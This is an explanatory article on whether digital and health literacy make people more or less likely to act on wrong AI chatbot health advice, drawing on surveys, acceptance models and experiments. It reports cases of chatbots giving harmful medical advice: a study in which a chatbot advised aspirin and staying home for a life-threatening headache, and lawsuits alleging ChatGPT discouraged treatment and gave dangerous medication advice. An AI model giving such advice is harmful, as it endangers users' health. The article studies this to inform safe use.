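# Digital literacy and over-trust in AI health advice

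## The question and the terms it needs

Digital literacy is the ability to find, use and evaluate information and services on digital devices. Over-trust in AI health advice means trusting the health answers of a chatbot or other artificial intelligence tool more than their reliability warrants. The two may be connected, because people who are good with phones and apps are more willing to try health tools, but that skill does not enable them to judge whether a medical answer is right. Researchers disagree about whether higher digital literacy leads people to act on wrong AI health advice more often or less often.

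*Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Mesquite, Texas, who takes weight-loss injections. When she has a question about a symptom, she asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, instead of calling her doctor. "It'll let me know if something's serious or not," she said. She typically asks it before she books an appointment. Nothing in the article suggests that ChatGPT misled her, but a wrong answer would probably have looked much like a right one.

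Andrew Bean, a researcher at Oxford, gives an example of such an answer in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026). Bean and his colleagues gave volunteers medical scenarios to discuss with a chatbot. One volunteer typed "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. Another described the same life-threatening condition without that phrase, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home. OpenAI objects that the experiment used an older version of ChatGPT, and newer models may well do better. Still, the second volunteer had no trouble using the chatbot but didn't know that one detail mattered more than the rest.

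### How many people ask, and how many check

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day bring health questions to ChatGPT. Each week, one in four of its more than 800 million regular users do so, or roughly 200 million people. By July, OpenAI's weekly figure had passed 300 million, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. That month OpenAI also launched a feature, described in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), that lets American users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot. The feature moves chatbots further into mHealth, the usual name for health services and information that reach people through phones, apps and wearable devices.

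Most surveys of American adults that ask about any AI chatbot find that about three in ten use one for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center. In it, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25% said they use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a May poll by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% reported monthly use, up from 17% two years earlier. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use grew most among adults aged 45 and older and among first-time users.

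Chatbot use differs widely by education in one of these surveys but little in the other. Kikuchi and colleagues counted 44% of college graduates as health users of chatbots, compared with 23% of people with a high-school education or less. KFF found that about three in ten people in each education group were monthly users. Education may be more closely related to having tried a chatbot than to using one regularly, but the surveys differ in other ways, and education is at best a rough proxy for digital literacy.

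There is less data on how often people check the advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 members of an online research panel in May 2024. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, about 48% had followed its advice and about 19% had cross-checked it. These users reported higher rates of both for search engines and health websites, so they were warier of acting on chatbot advice but also verified it less. The sample is small and the chatbots are long out of date, so these figures are a historical baseline and not an estimate for today.

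Newer and larger polls measure related behaviour. In a poll from February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information in the past year. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who asked about mental health. One in five adults under 30 had asked about physical health and not followed up, about twice the share among older adults. These figures don't measure how many people checked the AI's answer, because someone can see a doctor about something else and never mention the chatbot, or compare the answer with a hospital's website without seeing a doctor.

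Gallup came closer to measuring action. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users skipped a visit to a provider within the past 30 days because of what an AI tool told them. Those users relied on the advice, but some of the visits may have been unnecessary, in which case the advice was sound. In the same survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. This figure leaves out any unsafe advice that users did not recognise as unsafe.

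Two lawsuits against OpenAI concern bad advice that users allegedly did not recognise. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a Florida man's claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, nearly killed him. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, alleges that the chatbot gave her dangerous advice. These are allegations, and they don't show how often such harm occurs.

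In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health information, rising to 69% among people who use AI for health at least monthly. College graduates were more confident than people with less education. Two years earlier, Presiado, Montero and colleagues (2024) found that 56% were *not* confident, though they asked about chatbot information in general. Neither poll tested whether people could spot false information, so the rise in confidence isn't evidence that they have become better at it.

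### Four kinds of literacy

Studies in this field use four overlapping terms, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. The headache scenario helps to distinguish them.

Digital literacy lets a person reach a chatbot and use it without trouble. Its full definition also includes evaluating what one finds, but that is a general skill and need not include medical knowledge. Health literacy is the ability to find, understand, appraise and use health information from any source. A health-literate person might know that a sudden, violent headache can be an emergency, and would therefore mention it or distrust the aspirin advice.

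eHealth literacy is the ability to find, appraise and use health information from electronic sources. Researchers commonly measure it with eHEALS, a questionnaire in which people rate themselves on eight statements, for a total between 8 and 40. The people whom Yun and Bickmore surveyed averaged 30.8. Because the scores are self-ratings, they may reflect confidence as much as skill.

AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems are, how they work and where they fail. Some researchers test it, and others ask people to rate their own. In the headache case, it would mean knowing that a chatbot works from the description it receives and can answer fluently even when that description leaves out a vital fact. That knowledge might prompt a second question, but it would not supply the medical fact.

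Technology self-efficacy often appears alongside these four. It is confidence in one's ability to use technology, which is a belief rather than a skill, although questionnaires for the two can look very similar.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude towards a tool, while reliance is acting on its advice. People can rely on a tool without strongly trusting it. In the Gallup survey, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, yet 14% had skipped a visit because of it. At least 10% of recent users had therefore skipped a visit because of advice they did not strongly trust.

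Reported trust also depends on how pollsters ask about it. In a Gallup poll, Raynes and Maese found that a third of recent users trusted AI health information, a third distrusted it and a third were neutral, while KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount. Gallup's respondents could choose "neither", which probably explains part of the gap.

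In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) asked 1,502 American participants to read exchanges between a fictional patient and a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants rated how credible the advice was and then, separately, whether the patient should take it. Even the second rating does not measure reliance, because the advice had no consequences for the participants.

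Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. In an experiment by Landrum and colleagues, participants found accurate advice less credible when it went against common sense, which suggests one source of under-reliance. The effect was larger when the scenario was chest pain than when it was diet.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches a tool's actual reliability. A person shows it by accepting the tool's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Knowing how often the tool is right is not enough, because someone who knows that a chatbot is right 95 times in 100, and therefore accepts every answer, still accepts the five wrong ones.

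Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgement. It produces two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as in the case of a patient who takes the aspirin and stays at home. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Naheed Ali, a physician whom Tanatarova interviewed, described a situation that could lead to an omission error, in which someone who is always tired asks which supplements help and gets a list of iron, B12 and vitamin D. Every item may be reasonable, but the list does not mention thyroid trouble, sleep apnoea or depression as possible causes, and a user who treats it as complete will not look for them.

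Over-reliance can also occur without automation bias. A user may think hard about an answer, compare it with two websites, and still accept it because they lack medical knowledge. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because telling that user to be less complacent would not help.

### What acceptance studies measure

Much of the research on who takes up health apps and chatbots uses acceptance models, which explain why people adopt a technology. In the Technology Acceptance Model, usage intention (a person's stated plan to use a tool) rises with how useful and easy to use the person believes it is. In a later model, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, the belief in usefulness is named "performance expectancy", and the influence of other people and practical support are added as factors. Researchers have people rate statements about each factor, then estimate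 how strongly each one predicts intention. Digital literacy can be added as another predictor. The standard models have no term for whether the tool's answers are correct, so intention to use a dangerous chatbot counts the same as intention to use an excellent one.

### Separating acceptance from discernment

To take correctness into account, researchers can treat literacy as a *moderator*, a variable that changes the strength of the relation between two others. Medical scepticism was a moderator in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues. Participants who were more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent, so the effect of the source on perceived competence depended on the participant's scepticism.

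For reliance on health advice, the relation of interest is between an answer's being correct and a user's accepting it. One equation covers it:

acceptance = b0 + b1·Correct + b2·Literacy + b3·(Correct × Literacy)

*Correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Literacy* is 1 for more literate users and 0 for everyone else. When the answer is wrong, both terms containing *Correct* are zero and the two groups differ only by b2, so b2 is literacy's effect on accepting wrong answers, or over-reliance. The last coefficient, b3, is literacy's effect on telling right answers from wrong ones, or how much wider the gap in acceptance between the two is for more literate users.

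Some invented numbers show why a study needs both.

| | Accept right answers | Accept wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More literate users | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Other users | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Here b0 is 45%, and b1, b2 and b3 each happen to be 15 points. The literate users discriminate twice as well, but they also over-rely more. A researcher could therefore correctly report that literacy helps, by looking only at b3, or that it harms, by looking only at b2.

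Which group is better off depends on how often the chatbot errs and how much harm each mistake does. If it gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the literate users accept 6 of the wrong answers and reject 9 of the right ones. The others accept 4.5 wrong answers on average and reject 36 right ones. The literate users therefore make far fewer mistakes, 15 against 40.5. But counting mistakes may be the wrong measure, because accepting advice to "stay at home" with a bleed in the brain can be fatal, while rejecting sound advice about a cold does little harm.

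It is hard to tell whether literacy increases or reduces over-reliance from a survey that records only whether people follow a chatbot's advice. In this example, when 90% of answers are right, literate users accept 87% of all answers and other users accept 58.5%, a difference of 28.5 points. If literacy instead reduced over-reliance, so that literate users accepted just 35% of wrong answers, their overall acceptance would fall only to 84.5%, and the difference would still be 26 points. To estimate b2, a study must show people answers known to be wrong and record how they respond.

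The equation also doesn't account for how many answers a person seeks, only for what happens once they have one. If literate users ask twice as many questions, they get twice as many wrong answers, and they could act on more of them even if b2 is zero or somewhat negative.

Three views of digital literacy's role follow from this. The first is that literacy increases reliance on wrong advice, because people at ease with digital tools use them more, find them more useful and come to trust them. The second is that literacy protects against this, because digital skills include evaluating a source and noticing when an answer needs checking. The third is that literacy matters less than habit and prior trust, so people who depend on a chatbot, or who trusted it from the start, accept its errors whatever their level of skill.

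## The case that literacy raises adoption and with it reliance

Digital literacy could increase over-reliance by increasing use, since people rarely act on a chatbot's wrong answer unless they have asked it something. People who are at ease with apps are more likely to try a health chatbot, find it useful and go back to it, and each question carries some chance of a wrong answer that they will believe. A literate user may be better than average at spotting errors and still act on more of them than someone who never opens the app. The argument holds as long as literacy raises use by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of believing any given wrong answer.

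A stronger version of the argument is that literacy also raises trust. Someone who gets a clear answer in seconds may take that ease as a sign that the answer is correct. In the acceptance equation above, b2 would then be positive, because literate users would accept a larger share of wrong answers. Both versions start from the claim that literacy increases use, and most of the evidence for that claim comes from acceptance research.

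### How the models get from belief to use

In the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis and colleagues developed in the 1980s, outside factors such as the tool's design and the user's training shape the user's beliefs about how useful the tool is and how easy it is to use. A tool that seems easier to use also seems more useful, because the user expects to get more out of it for the same effort. Both beliefs shape the user's attitude to using the tool. That attitude and the belief that the tool is useful shape the intention to use it, which leads to use. Suppose a man with diabetes hears of an app that tracks his blood sugar. If he finds the menus easy to use, he is more likely to expect the app to help him, to like the idea of using it, to plan to use it and, eventually, to open it every morning.

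In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined eight earlier models, including this one, into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). According to *Acceptance and use of digital health technologies among physiotherapists in Germany* (2026), expected usefulness, expected ease and other people's influence affect the intention to use a technology, while practical support mainly affects use itself. A patient may intend to use a hospital's website but be unable to because they don't have a working phone. Later health studies also linked practical support to intention. In the original theory, age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary strengthen or weaken these relationships, but their effects have varied between technologies. UTAUT2, a 2012 extension, added enjoyment, price and habit.

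Survey respondents often rate the statements for each construct on a scale from 1 to 5. *Factors influencing the continuance intention of the women’s health WeChat public account* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 853 women at a hospital gynaecology department in Hebei, China, who had all read health accounts on the messaging app WeChat. The table paraphrases one statement for each construct.

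| Construct | What it means | Statement to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The tool will be useful | These accounts help me to stay healthy |
| Effort expectancy | The tool will be easy to use | Learning to use these accounts is easy for me |
| Social influence | Other people favour my using it | My friends influence me to follow these accounts |
| Facilitating conditions | I have the means and support to use it | I can get help if I have trouble using these accounts |
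| Usage intention | I plan to use it | I intend to go on following these accounts |

Researchers then estimate a standardised path coefficient for each arrow in the model. A coefficient of 0.30 means people who are one standard deviation higher on the first variable are on average 0.30 standard deviations higher on the second, with the other predictors held constant. Most of the data come from surveys conducted at a single point in time, so an arrow usually represents a correlation that the researchers interpret as a cause.

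Social influence is an exception, because a randomised trial has tested it. *The Impact of Chatbot Type and Normative Messaging on Chatbot Usage Intention* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 American adults saw one of several messages about a chatbot for cancer prevention. Messages about peers or family produced a stronger intention to use the chatbot than messages about experts. This supports the adoption argument a little, since a friend's recommendation is probably weaker evidence of medical accuracy than an expert's.

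### What the pooled studies show

*Determinants of Health Care Technology Adoption* (Thanthrige, 2025) pooled 50 studies of health technologies, including electronic records, telemedicine and mHealth apps. Thirty-five of the studies, with 20,723 participants, used UTAUT. The other 15 tested a model of how well a technology fits its task.

| Path | Pooled coefficient | Range across studies | Number of studies |
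|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy to intention | 0.304 | −0.02 to 0.75 | 35 |
| Effort expectancy to intention | 0.177 | −0.28 to 0.88 | 35 |
| Social influence to intention | 0.167 | −0.09 to 0.72 | 33 |
| Facilitating conditions to intention | 0.105 | −0.15 to 0.55 | 31 |
| Facilitating conditions to use | 0.155 | −0.11 to 0.56 | 13 |
| Intention to use | 0.199 | −0.31 to 0.54 | 17 |

Belief in a tool's usefulness is the best predictor of intention to use it, and every pooled coefficient is positive. But results vary widely between studies. Thanthrige reports heterogeneity between 82% and 95%, so sampling error accounts for only a small part of the variation. The rest presumably reflects differences in the tools, the people and the questionnaires. An average that combines nurses whose hospital has bought a records system with patients choosing an app may not describe either group.

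The averages also look more precise than they are. Thanthrige gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.290 to 0.317 for the path from performance expectancy to intention. Treating all 20,723 participants as a single sample would give an interval about that wide, and fully allowing for differences between studies would widen it. Thanthrige did not test for publication bias either, so the coefficients may be too high.

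For this argument, the evidence is weakest on whether intention leads to use. Only 17 of the 35 studies estimated that link, and three of those found a significant negative relation. The models predict intention much better. *Acceptance of Medical History-Taking Supported by Artificial Intelligence and Chatbots* (Haug, Currle and Weber, 2026), a representative German survey about chatbots that take a patient's medical history, found that performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence explained about half the variance in intention. By contrast, a coefficient of 0.199, taken alone, corresponds to about 4% of the variance in use.

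### Literacy as a cause of usefulness and ease

Neither model originally included literacy. It fits most naturally at the start, among the outside factors that make a tool seem useful and easy to use. Min and colleagues put eHealth literacy there and found coefficients of 0.244 for its path to performance expectancy, 0.316 for its path to effort expectancy, and 0.158 for its direct path to the intention to keep using the accounts. The direct effect and the statistically significant indirect effects add up to about 0.28, excluding any through self-efficacy.

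Self-efficacy, or confidence in using the accounts, had much larger coefficients in the same model, at 0.502 for performance expectancy and 0.559 for effort expectancy. Veiga (2026), in *Adoption of Internet of Things in Health Care*, found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 109 papers on connected health devices such as wearables, with pooled values of 0.578 and 0.604. If confidence drives uptake more than ability does, the people who adopt a tool most readily may not be the ones best able to judge it.

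The largest coefficient for literacy itself comes from a study in Taiwan, *eHealth Literacy Mediating Social Support and Technology Acceptance* (Shiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed questionnaires from 169 patients with chronic kidney disease, diabetes or cardiovascular disease. eHealth literacy predicted acceptance of eHealth technology with a coefficient of 0.782. In the questionnaires' own units, patients who scored ten points higher on literacy (on a scale from 35 to 140) scored about five points higher on acceptance (on a scale from 21 to 84). Age and education added nothing significant once literacy was in the model.

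The coefficient of 0.782 is probably this high partly because the two questionnaires measure some of the same opinions. The literacy questionnaire covers motivation to engage with digital services and whether those services suit the person's needs. The acceptance questionnaire covers usefulness, ease, attitude and intention. A patient who reports being motivated to use digital health services is already partly reporting that they accept them. The patients were also rating eHealth technology in general, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots.

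In *eHealth literacy and attitudes towards use of artificial intelligence among university students*, Alam, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 237 university students in the United Arab Emirates about ChatGPT. They split the students into high- and low-literacy groups by eHEALS score and compared the groups on nine attitude scales. The groups differed significantly on only one scale, ChatGPT's utility in healthcare, which includes help with diagnosing one's own symptoms. The high-literacy group averaged 2.93 out of 5 on this scale and the low-literacy group 2.66 (p = 0.013).

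This is weak support. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3, so the more literate students were still sceptical on average, only less so. With nine comparisons, there is also roughly a one-in-nine chance of at least one result this strong even if literacy makes no difference to any of them.

The similar ratings of ChatGPT's ease of use may be more informative than the differences on other scales. The ratings were 3.90 and 3.85, and nine in ten students agreed that it was easy to use. Digital skill helped people get past the menus, forms and passwords of older health tools, but a chatbot requires little more than a typed sentence. At least among students, literacy may no longer increase use by making the tool easier to use, though it could still do so for people who struggle with a phone.

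### Do more literate people use chatbots more?

Surveys of actual use have mixed results. In *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT*, Alzahrani, Almarghalani and colleagues (2026) asked 735 adults in Saudi Arabia whether they had ever used ChatGPT for health. Of those who rated their own health literacy as low, 49% had, compared with 62% of those who rated it as moderate and 75.5% of those who rated it as high.

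The gradient weakened and lost statistical significance when Alzahrani and colleagues adjusted for age, education, attitudes and other factors. Younger and more educated people used ChatGPT more, and if they also rated their health literacy higher, that could explain some of the gradient. But the researchers also adjusted for how useful people thought ChatGPT was. If literacy raises use by making the tool seem useful, as the acceptance models suggest, that adjustment removes part of literacy's effect. So the unadjusted figures may overstate the effect, and the adjusted ones may understate it.

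A survey of older Americans found the opposite for health literacy. In *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026), 63% of 574 participants (mean age 58) had used ChatGPT for medical information. People with inadequate health literacy had 2.36 times the odds of having done so as people with adequate health literacy. However, people with a graduate degree also had 2.57 times the odds of those with a high-school education or less.

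These results conflict less than they appear to. Almost all the participants used the internet more than once a day, so few lacked the digital skill to reach a chatbot. Among people with that skill, those who find medical information hard to understand have more reason to ask a chatbot to explain it. Digital literacy could therefore increase chatbot use while health literacy reduces it, and a study that measures only one of them, or combines the two, could find either a positive or a negative association with use.

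### Literacy as a moderator

Literacy may also change how strongly people respond to a tool's features. In *Avatar customization, social presence, and eHealth literacy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had 415 people in China design an avatar, explore a virtual hospital and have a simulated consultation. Participants then rated their "social presence" (the sense of human contact and warmth), their eHealth literacy and their intention to use such a hospital. Social presence was linked more strongly to intention to use among more literate participants (interaction 0.132).

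Literacy's own coefficient in this model was −0.42, which looks like evidence that literate people were less willing to use the hospital. It isn't quite that. In a model with an interaction, −0.42 is literacy's effect when social presence equals zero, and the scale starts at 1. Assuming that the scores went in on their original five-point scales, the effect of one more point of literacy on intention is:

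effect of literacy = −0.42 + 0.132 × social presence

This comes to about −0.29 when social presence is 1, close to zero when it is 3, and +0.24 when it is 5. Literate users were more willing than others when the hospital felt warm and human, and less willing when it felt impersonal. The literacy questions were about the virtual hospital itself, such as whether participants knew where to find its resources, so the answers may partly reflect how well the visit had gone.

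Warmth is a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is right, so this finding helps the bolder version of the adoption argument. A December 2025 survey of 420 people in China is more useful because it covers generative AI and includes perceived accuracy. In *Why do I use generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) to seek health information?*, Zhu and Ding (2026) found that digital health literacy predicted the intention to use such tools for health, with a coefficient of 0.271. They also tested whether literacy changed the effects of three perceptions. It strengthened the effects of convenience (by 0.056) and human-likeness (by 0.041), but its interaction with perceived competence was only 0.014 and not significant.

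The direct effect of convenience on intention was about 0.185 for respondents one standard deviation above average in literacy and 0.073 for those one standard deviation below. For perceived competence, the effects were 0.134 and 0.106. Ideally, the pattern would be the opposite, with literate people attending more to competence and caring less about how human the chatbot seems. Zhu and Ding suggest that most users cannot check specialised medical information, whatever their digital health literacy.

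Still, these interactions are small, and Zhu and Ding did not test whether they differ from one another. The respondents were mostly under 26, came from a convenience sample and reported only their intentions. The finding suggests how literacy could increase misplaced trust, but it doesn't show that literate people accepted more wrong answers.

Studies also disagree about whether literacy comes before or after finding an app useful. Min and colleagues put literacy first. *Determinants of Behavioral Intention to Use Digital Healthcare Services* (2026), a study of a health app in Bangladesh, puts it second, with eHealth literacy mediating the effects of trust, social influence and performance expectancy. Both orders are plausible, since people who like health apps use them and get better at using them. Researchers cannot tell which comes first from a survey taken at one time, and if use builds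 literacy, the correlation between them overstates how much literacy builds use.

### How far literacy moves actual use

Chaining the paths gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that one standard deviation more literacy raises both performance expectancy and effort expectancy by 0.30 standard deviations. This is an assumption, but it is close to what Min and colleagues found. With Thanthrige's pooled coefficients, the rest follows by multiplication:

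change in intention = 0.30 × 0.304 + 0.30 × 0.177 = 0.144

change in use = 0.144 × 0.199 = 0.029

Predicted use rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations. If use follows a bell curve, that moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The effect shrinks at every step because each coefficient is well below 1, and the step from intention to actual use cuts the remaining effect by four-fifths.

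The result depends heavily on which coefficients are used. Veiga's pooled value for the path from intention to use is 0.563, nearly three times Thanthrige's. With Veiga's figures throughout, predicted use rises by about 0.09. Veiga converted path coefficients into approximate correlations by adding 0.05, but this explains little of the gap between the two values. People may simply be more likely to follow through on plans to use wearables.

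The estimate also depends on which paths are included. If literacy raises facilitating conditions by the same 0.30, because skilled users can solve their own problems, Thanthrige's coefficients add about 0.05. A direct path from literacy to intention of 0.158, as in the WeChat survey, would add 0.03. A defender of the adoption argument could fairly include both paths and reach 0.11. Veiga's coefficients would give about 0.47, but more than half of that comes from the path between facilitating conditions and use, which only three of Veiga's studies measured.

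None of these sums is a real estimate, because they combine coefficients from different populations and treat every correlation as a cause. But they show that a large coefficient for acceptance, such as the 0.782 from Taiwan, doesn't imply an equally large effect on what people do. The smaller sums are also hard to reconcile with the Saudi survey, in which use was 49% in the lowest literacy group and 75.5% in the highest. Either these sums miss much of what connects literacy with use, or age, education and similar factors produce most of that gap.

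### The missing variable

Even if these models predicted uptake perfectly, they could not identify over-reliance, because none of their variables records whether the tool's output is correct. They include accuracy only as a belief of the user. In the survey by Zhu and Ding, one item for perceived competence is "I believe that GenAI can provide accurate health information." An item for trust measures whether respondents believe that basing health decisions on generative AI will have no negative consequences for them. Strong agreement is over-trust if the chatbot often errs and may be calibrated trust if it almost never does, but the respondent's score and predicted intention are the same in both cases.

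*The Role of Rating Valence in AI Skin Cancer App Acceptance* (2026) adds trust to the Technology Acceptance Model, defining it as the belief that a system performs reliably and safely. Veiga's pooled coefficient for the path from trust to intention is 0.294, so people who hold this belief plan to use health devices more. Adding trust to the model still doesn't show whether the belief is justified, which would require data on the device's performance.

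People get slower and more confusing feedback on health advice than on directions from a navigation app, where a wrong turn is soon obvious. Most minor complaints go away whatever the advice was, and the chatbot may get the credit. An acceptance researcher might argue that as users discover a tool's errors, its perceived usefulness falls and they use it less. That is reasonable for a navigation app, but less so for a health chatbot.

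Knowing that AI tools make mistakes also does not seem to keep people from using them. Alzahrani and colleagues found that users and non-users of ChatGPT scored about equally on knowledge of its limits, such as the risk of inaccurate advice. Users thought it was more useful, and each extra point on the 29-point usefulness scale was associated with 19% higher odds of use. People can know that a tool makes mistakes and use it for its convenience, yet be unable to tell which answers are wrong. They can also use it without acting on its answers, so these data do not measure reliance.

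The models are therefore good evidence only for uptake. To get from there to harm, the adoption argument needs further quantities from elsewhere.

### Counting exposure to wrong answers

The argument becomes precise as a product of four quantities:

wrong answers acted on = people × share using the chatbot × share of answers wrong × share of wrong answers acted on

Take two groups of 1,000 people, in which each user asks one question. The figures are invented.

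| | More literate group | Less literate group |
|---|---|---|
| Share using the chatbot | 60% | 30% |
| Share of answers wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers received | 60 | 30 |
| Share of wrong answers acted on | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong answers acted on | 24 | 18 |

Literate users are more careful, acting on 40% of the wrong answers they get, compared with 60% in the other group. But twice as many of them ask, so they act on more wrong answers in total, 24 compared with 18. An experiment that gave both groups the same wrong answers would therefore correctly show that literacy protects users, even though a count of incidents in the population would correctly show more among the literate.

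With twice the exposure, literate users would have fewer cases only if they acted on wrong answers at less than half the other group's rate, which means below 30% in this example. If they also asked two questions each instead of one, their total would rise to 48. But literate users may describe their symptoms better and so get better answers. If only 7% of their answers were wrong, their total would fall to about 17, just below the other group's. The result depends on modest differences in quantities that acceptance surveys don't measure.

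A critic can reply that the same calculation applies to good advice. The literate group receives 540 right answers and the other group 270. If both act on 80% of them, the literate group acts on 216 more right answers and six more wrong ones. It is then worse off overall only if acting on a wrong answer does, on average, more than 36 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, which is more plausible for chest pain than for a cold.

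People who don't use a chatbot also get wrong advice from websites, relatives and their own guesswork. In the example, 400 people in the literate group and 700 in the other group rely on those sources. If more than 2% of them act on something wrong, the less literate group makes more mistakes in total, even though it makes fewer that involve AI. So even if literacy raises reliance on wrong AI advice by raising adoption, that isn't necessarily a reason to keep people away from chatbots.

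Survey figures on chatbot use show how much protection literacy would need to provide. In the Saudi survey, the high-literacy group was about 1.5 times as likely as the low-literacy group to have used ChatGPT for health. If users in both groups ask equally often and get equally good answers, the high-literacy group acts on fewer wrong answers only if its users accept wrong answers at less than 65% of the other group's rate. Pew's usage figures, 44% for college graduates and 23% for people with a high-school education or less, would require a rate below about 52%. In KFF's poll, where monthly use hardly varied with education, almost any protective effect would be enough.

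## The case that literacy protects users

Literate users may ask chatbots more questions and still act on fewer wrong answers, if they catch enough of the errors. *Predicting the Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence for Health Information* (2026) suggests that higher health literacy could make people either trust AI tools more or scrutinise the answers more closely.

Scrutiny could protect people in two ways. Skilled users may check an answer against another source before they act on it, a skill that draws mainly on digital and eHealth literacy. People with AI literacy know how chatbots produce answers, so they may also find chatbots less impressive and trust them less from the start. This effect is called demystification.

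### Intending to check

The most direct support for checking comes from *Modeling Behavioral Determinants of Following and Verifying AI-Generated Health Advice* (Alhur and Alnasser, 2026), a Saudi survey of 487 adults who had used generative AI for health, conducted between March and June 2025. Respondents rated their own eHealth literacy on eHEALS, their technology self-efficacy, and their "cognitive load", the mental effort that information requires of them. They also rated their intention to verify AI health advice and their intention to follow it without verifying.

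People with higher eHealth literacy intended to verify more (a standardised coefficient of 0.36) and to follow unchecked advice less. People with higher self-efficacy showed the same pattern, with a coefficient of 0.25 for verifying. People who reported more cognitive load intended to verify less (−0.27) and to follow unchecked advice more (0.29). The proposed reason is that a long, dense answer uses up the attention readers need to question it, so they rely on cues such as fluent wording.

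This load seems to account for some of the association between literacy and verifying, since more literate respondents found the information less taxing. Alhur and Alnasser report the indirect effect as −0.09, but the sign is probably wrong. More literacy went with less load, and less load went with more verifying, so the indirect effect should be positive.

Self-efficacy also softened the effect of load, with an interaction of 0.10. If all the variables are in standard deviations from the average, then:

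effect of load on verifying = −0.27 + 0.10 × self-efficacy

The effect of a confusing answer on checking was −0.17 for someone one standard deviation above average in confidence and −0.37 for someone one standard deviation below. Confusing answers discouraged checking about half as much among the more confident people.

The survey has serious limits. It surveyed people only once, so habitual checking may have made them more literate. The researchers recruited through social media, academic WhatsApp groups and mailing lists, and their sample was 68% male and 74% university-educated. Most importantly, the survey measured only the intention to verify. People who rate themselves as good at evaluating online health information will probably also say that they would evaluate a chatbot's advice, whatever they do in practice. If checking follows intention about as closely as use did in the meta-analyses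 by Thanthrige and Veiga, one standard deviation more eHealth literacy would be associated with only 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations more checking.

A check also has to work. If users accept every wrong answer unless a check exposes it, then:

share of wrong answers accepted = 1 − (share checked × share of checks that expose the error)

Suppose that less literate users check 40% of wrong answers and that half of their checks expose the error. They then accept 80% of wrong answers. If literate users check 60% with the same success rate, they accept 70%, which may not be enough of an improvement to offset their heavier use. At the 65% threshold derived above from the Saudi ChatGPT survey, the high-literacy group accepts fewer wrong answers in total only if it accepts less than 52% (65% of 80%) of those it receives. Its members would have to check more than 96% of wrong answers if half of their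 checks exposed the error, or more than 60% if 80% of their checks did.

### When checking and being right come apart

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded people's behaviour rather than their intentions. They gave 199 online participants six multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, each with a chatbot's answer already shown. For each participant, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a web search button or use any other tool. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

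The researchers discuss digital literacy as a possible cause of checking, but they did not measure it separately. They measured "chatbot literacy" with a questionnaire adapted from an older one about the web. After the six questions, participants rated their familiarity with seven terms, including "token", "hallucination" and "prompt", from 1 (none) to 5 (full). The average was 2.66. This self-rating of AI vocabulary is a weak indicator of whether someone can search the web well.

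The table shows how chatbot literacy related to each behaviour. Each coefficient is the change in the log odds of that behaviour when literacy is one standard deviation higher, with trust, the chatbot's style and other factors held constant.

| Behaviour | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a non-AI web page | 0.58 | 0.201 |
| Opening another AI source | 0.39 | 0.317 |
| Choosing the right answer when the chatbot was wrong | 0.41 | 0.012 |
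| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | −0.15 | 0.372 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | −0.15 | 0.402 |

More literate participants did not check significantly more often, but they were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong. A coefficient of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.5, which raises the chance from about 15% to 21% at the model's baseline. Yazan and colleagues suggest that literacy helps people evaluate the information they find, even if it doesn't make them look for it.

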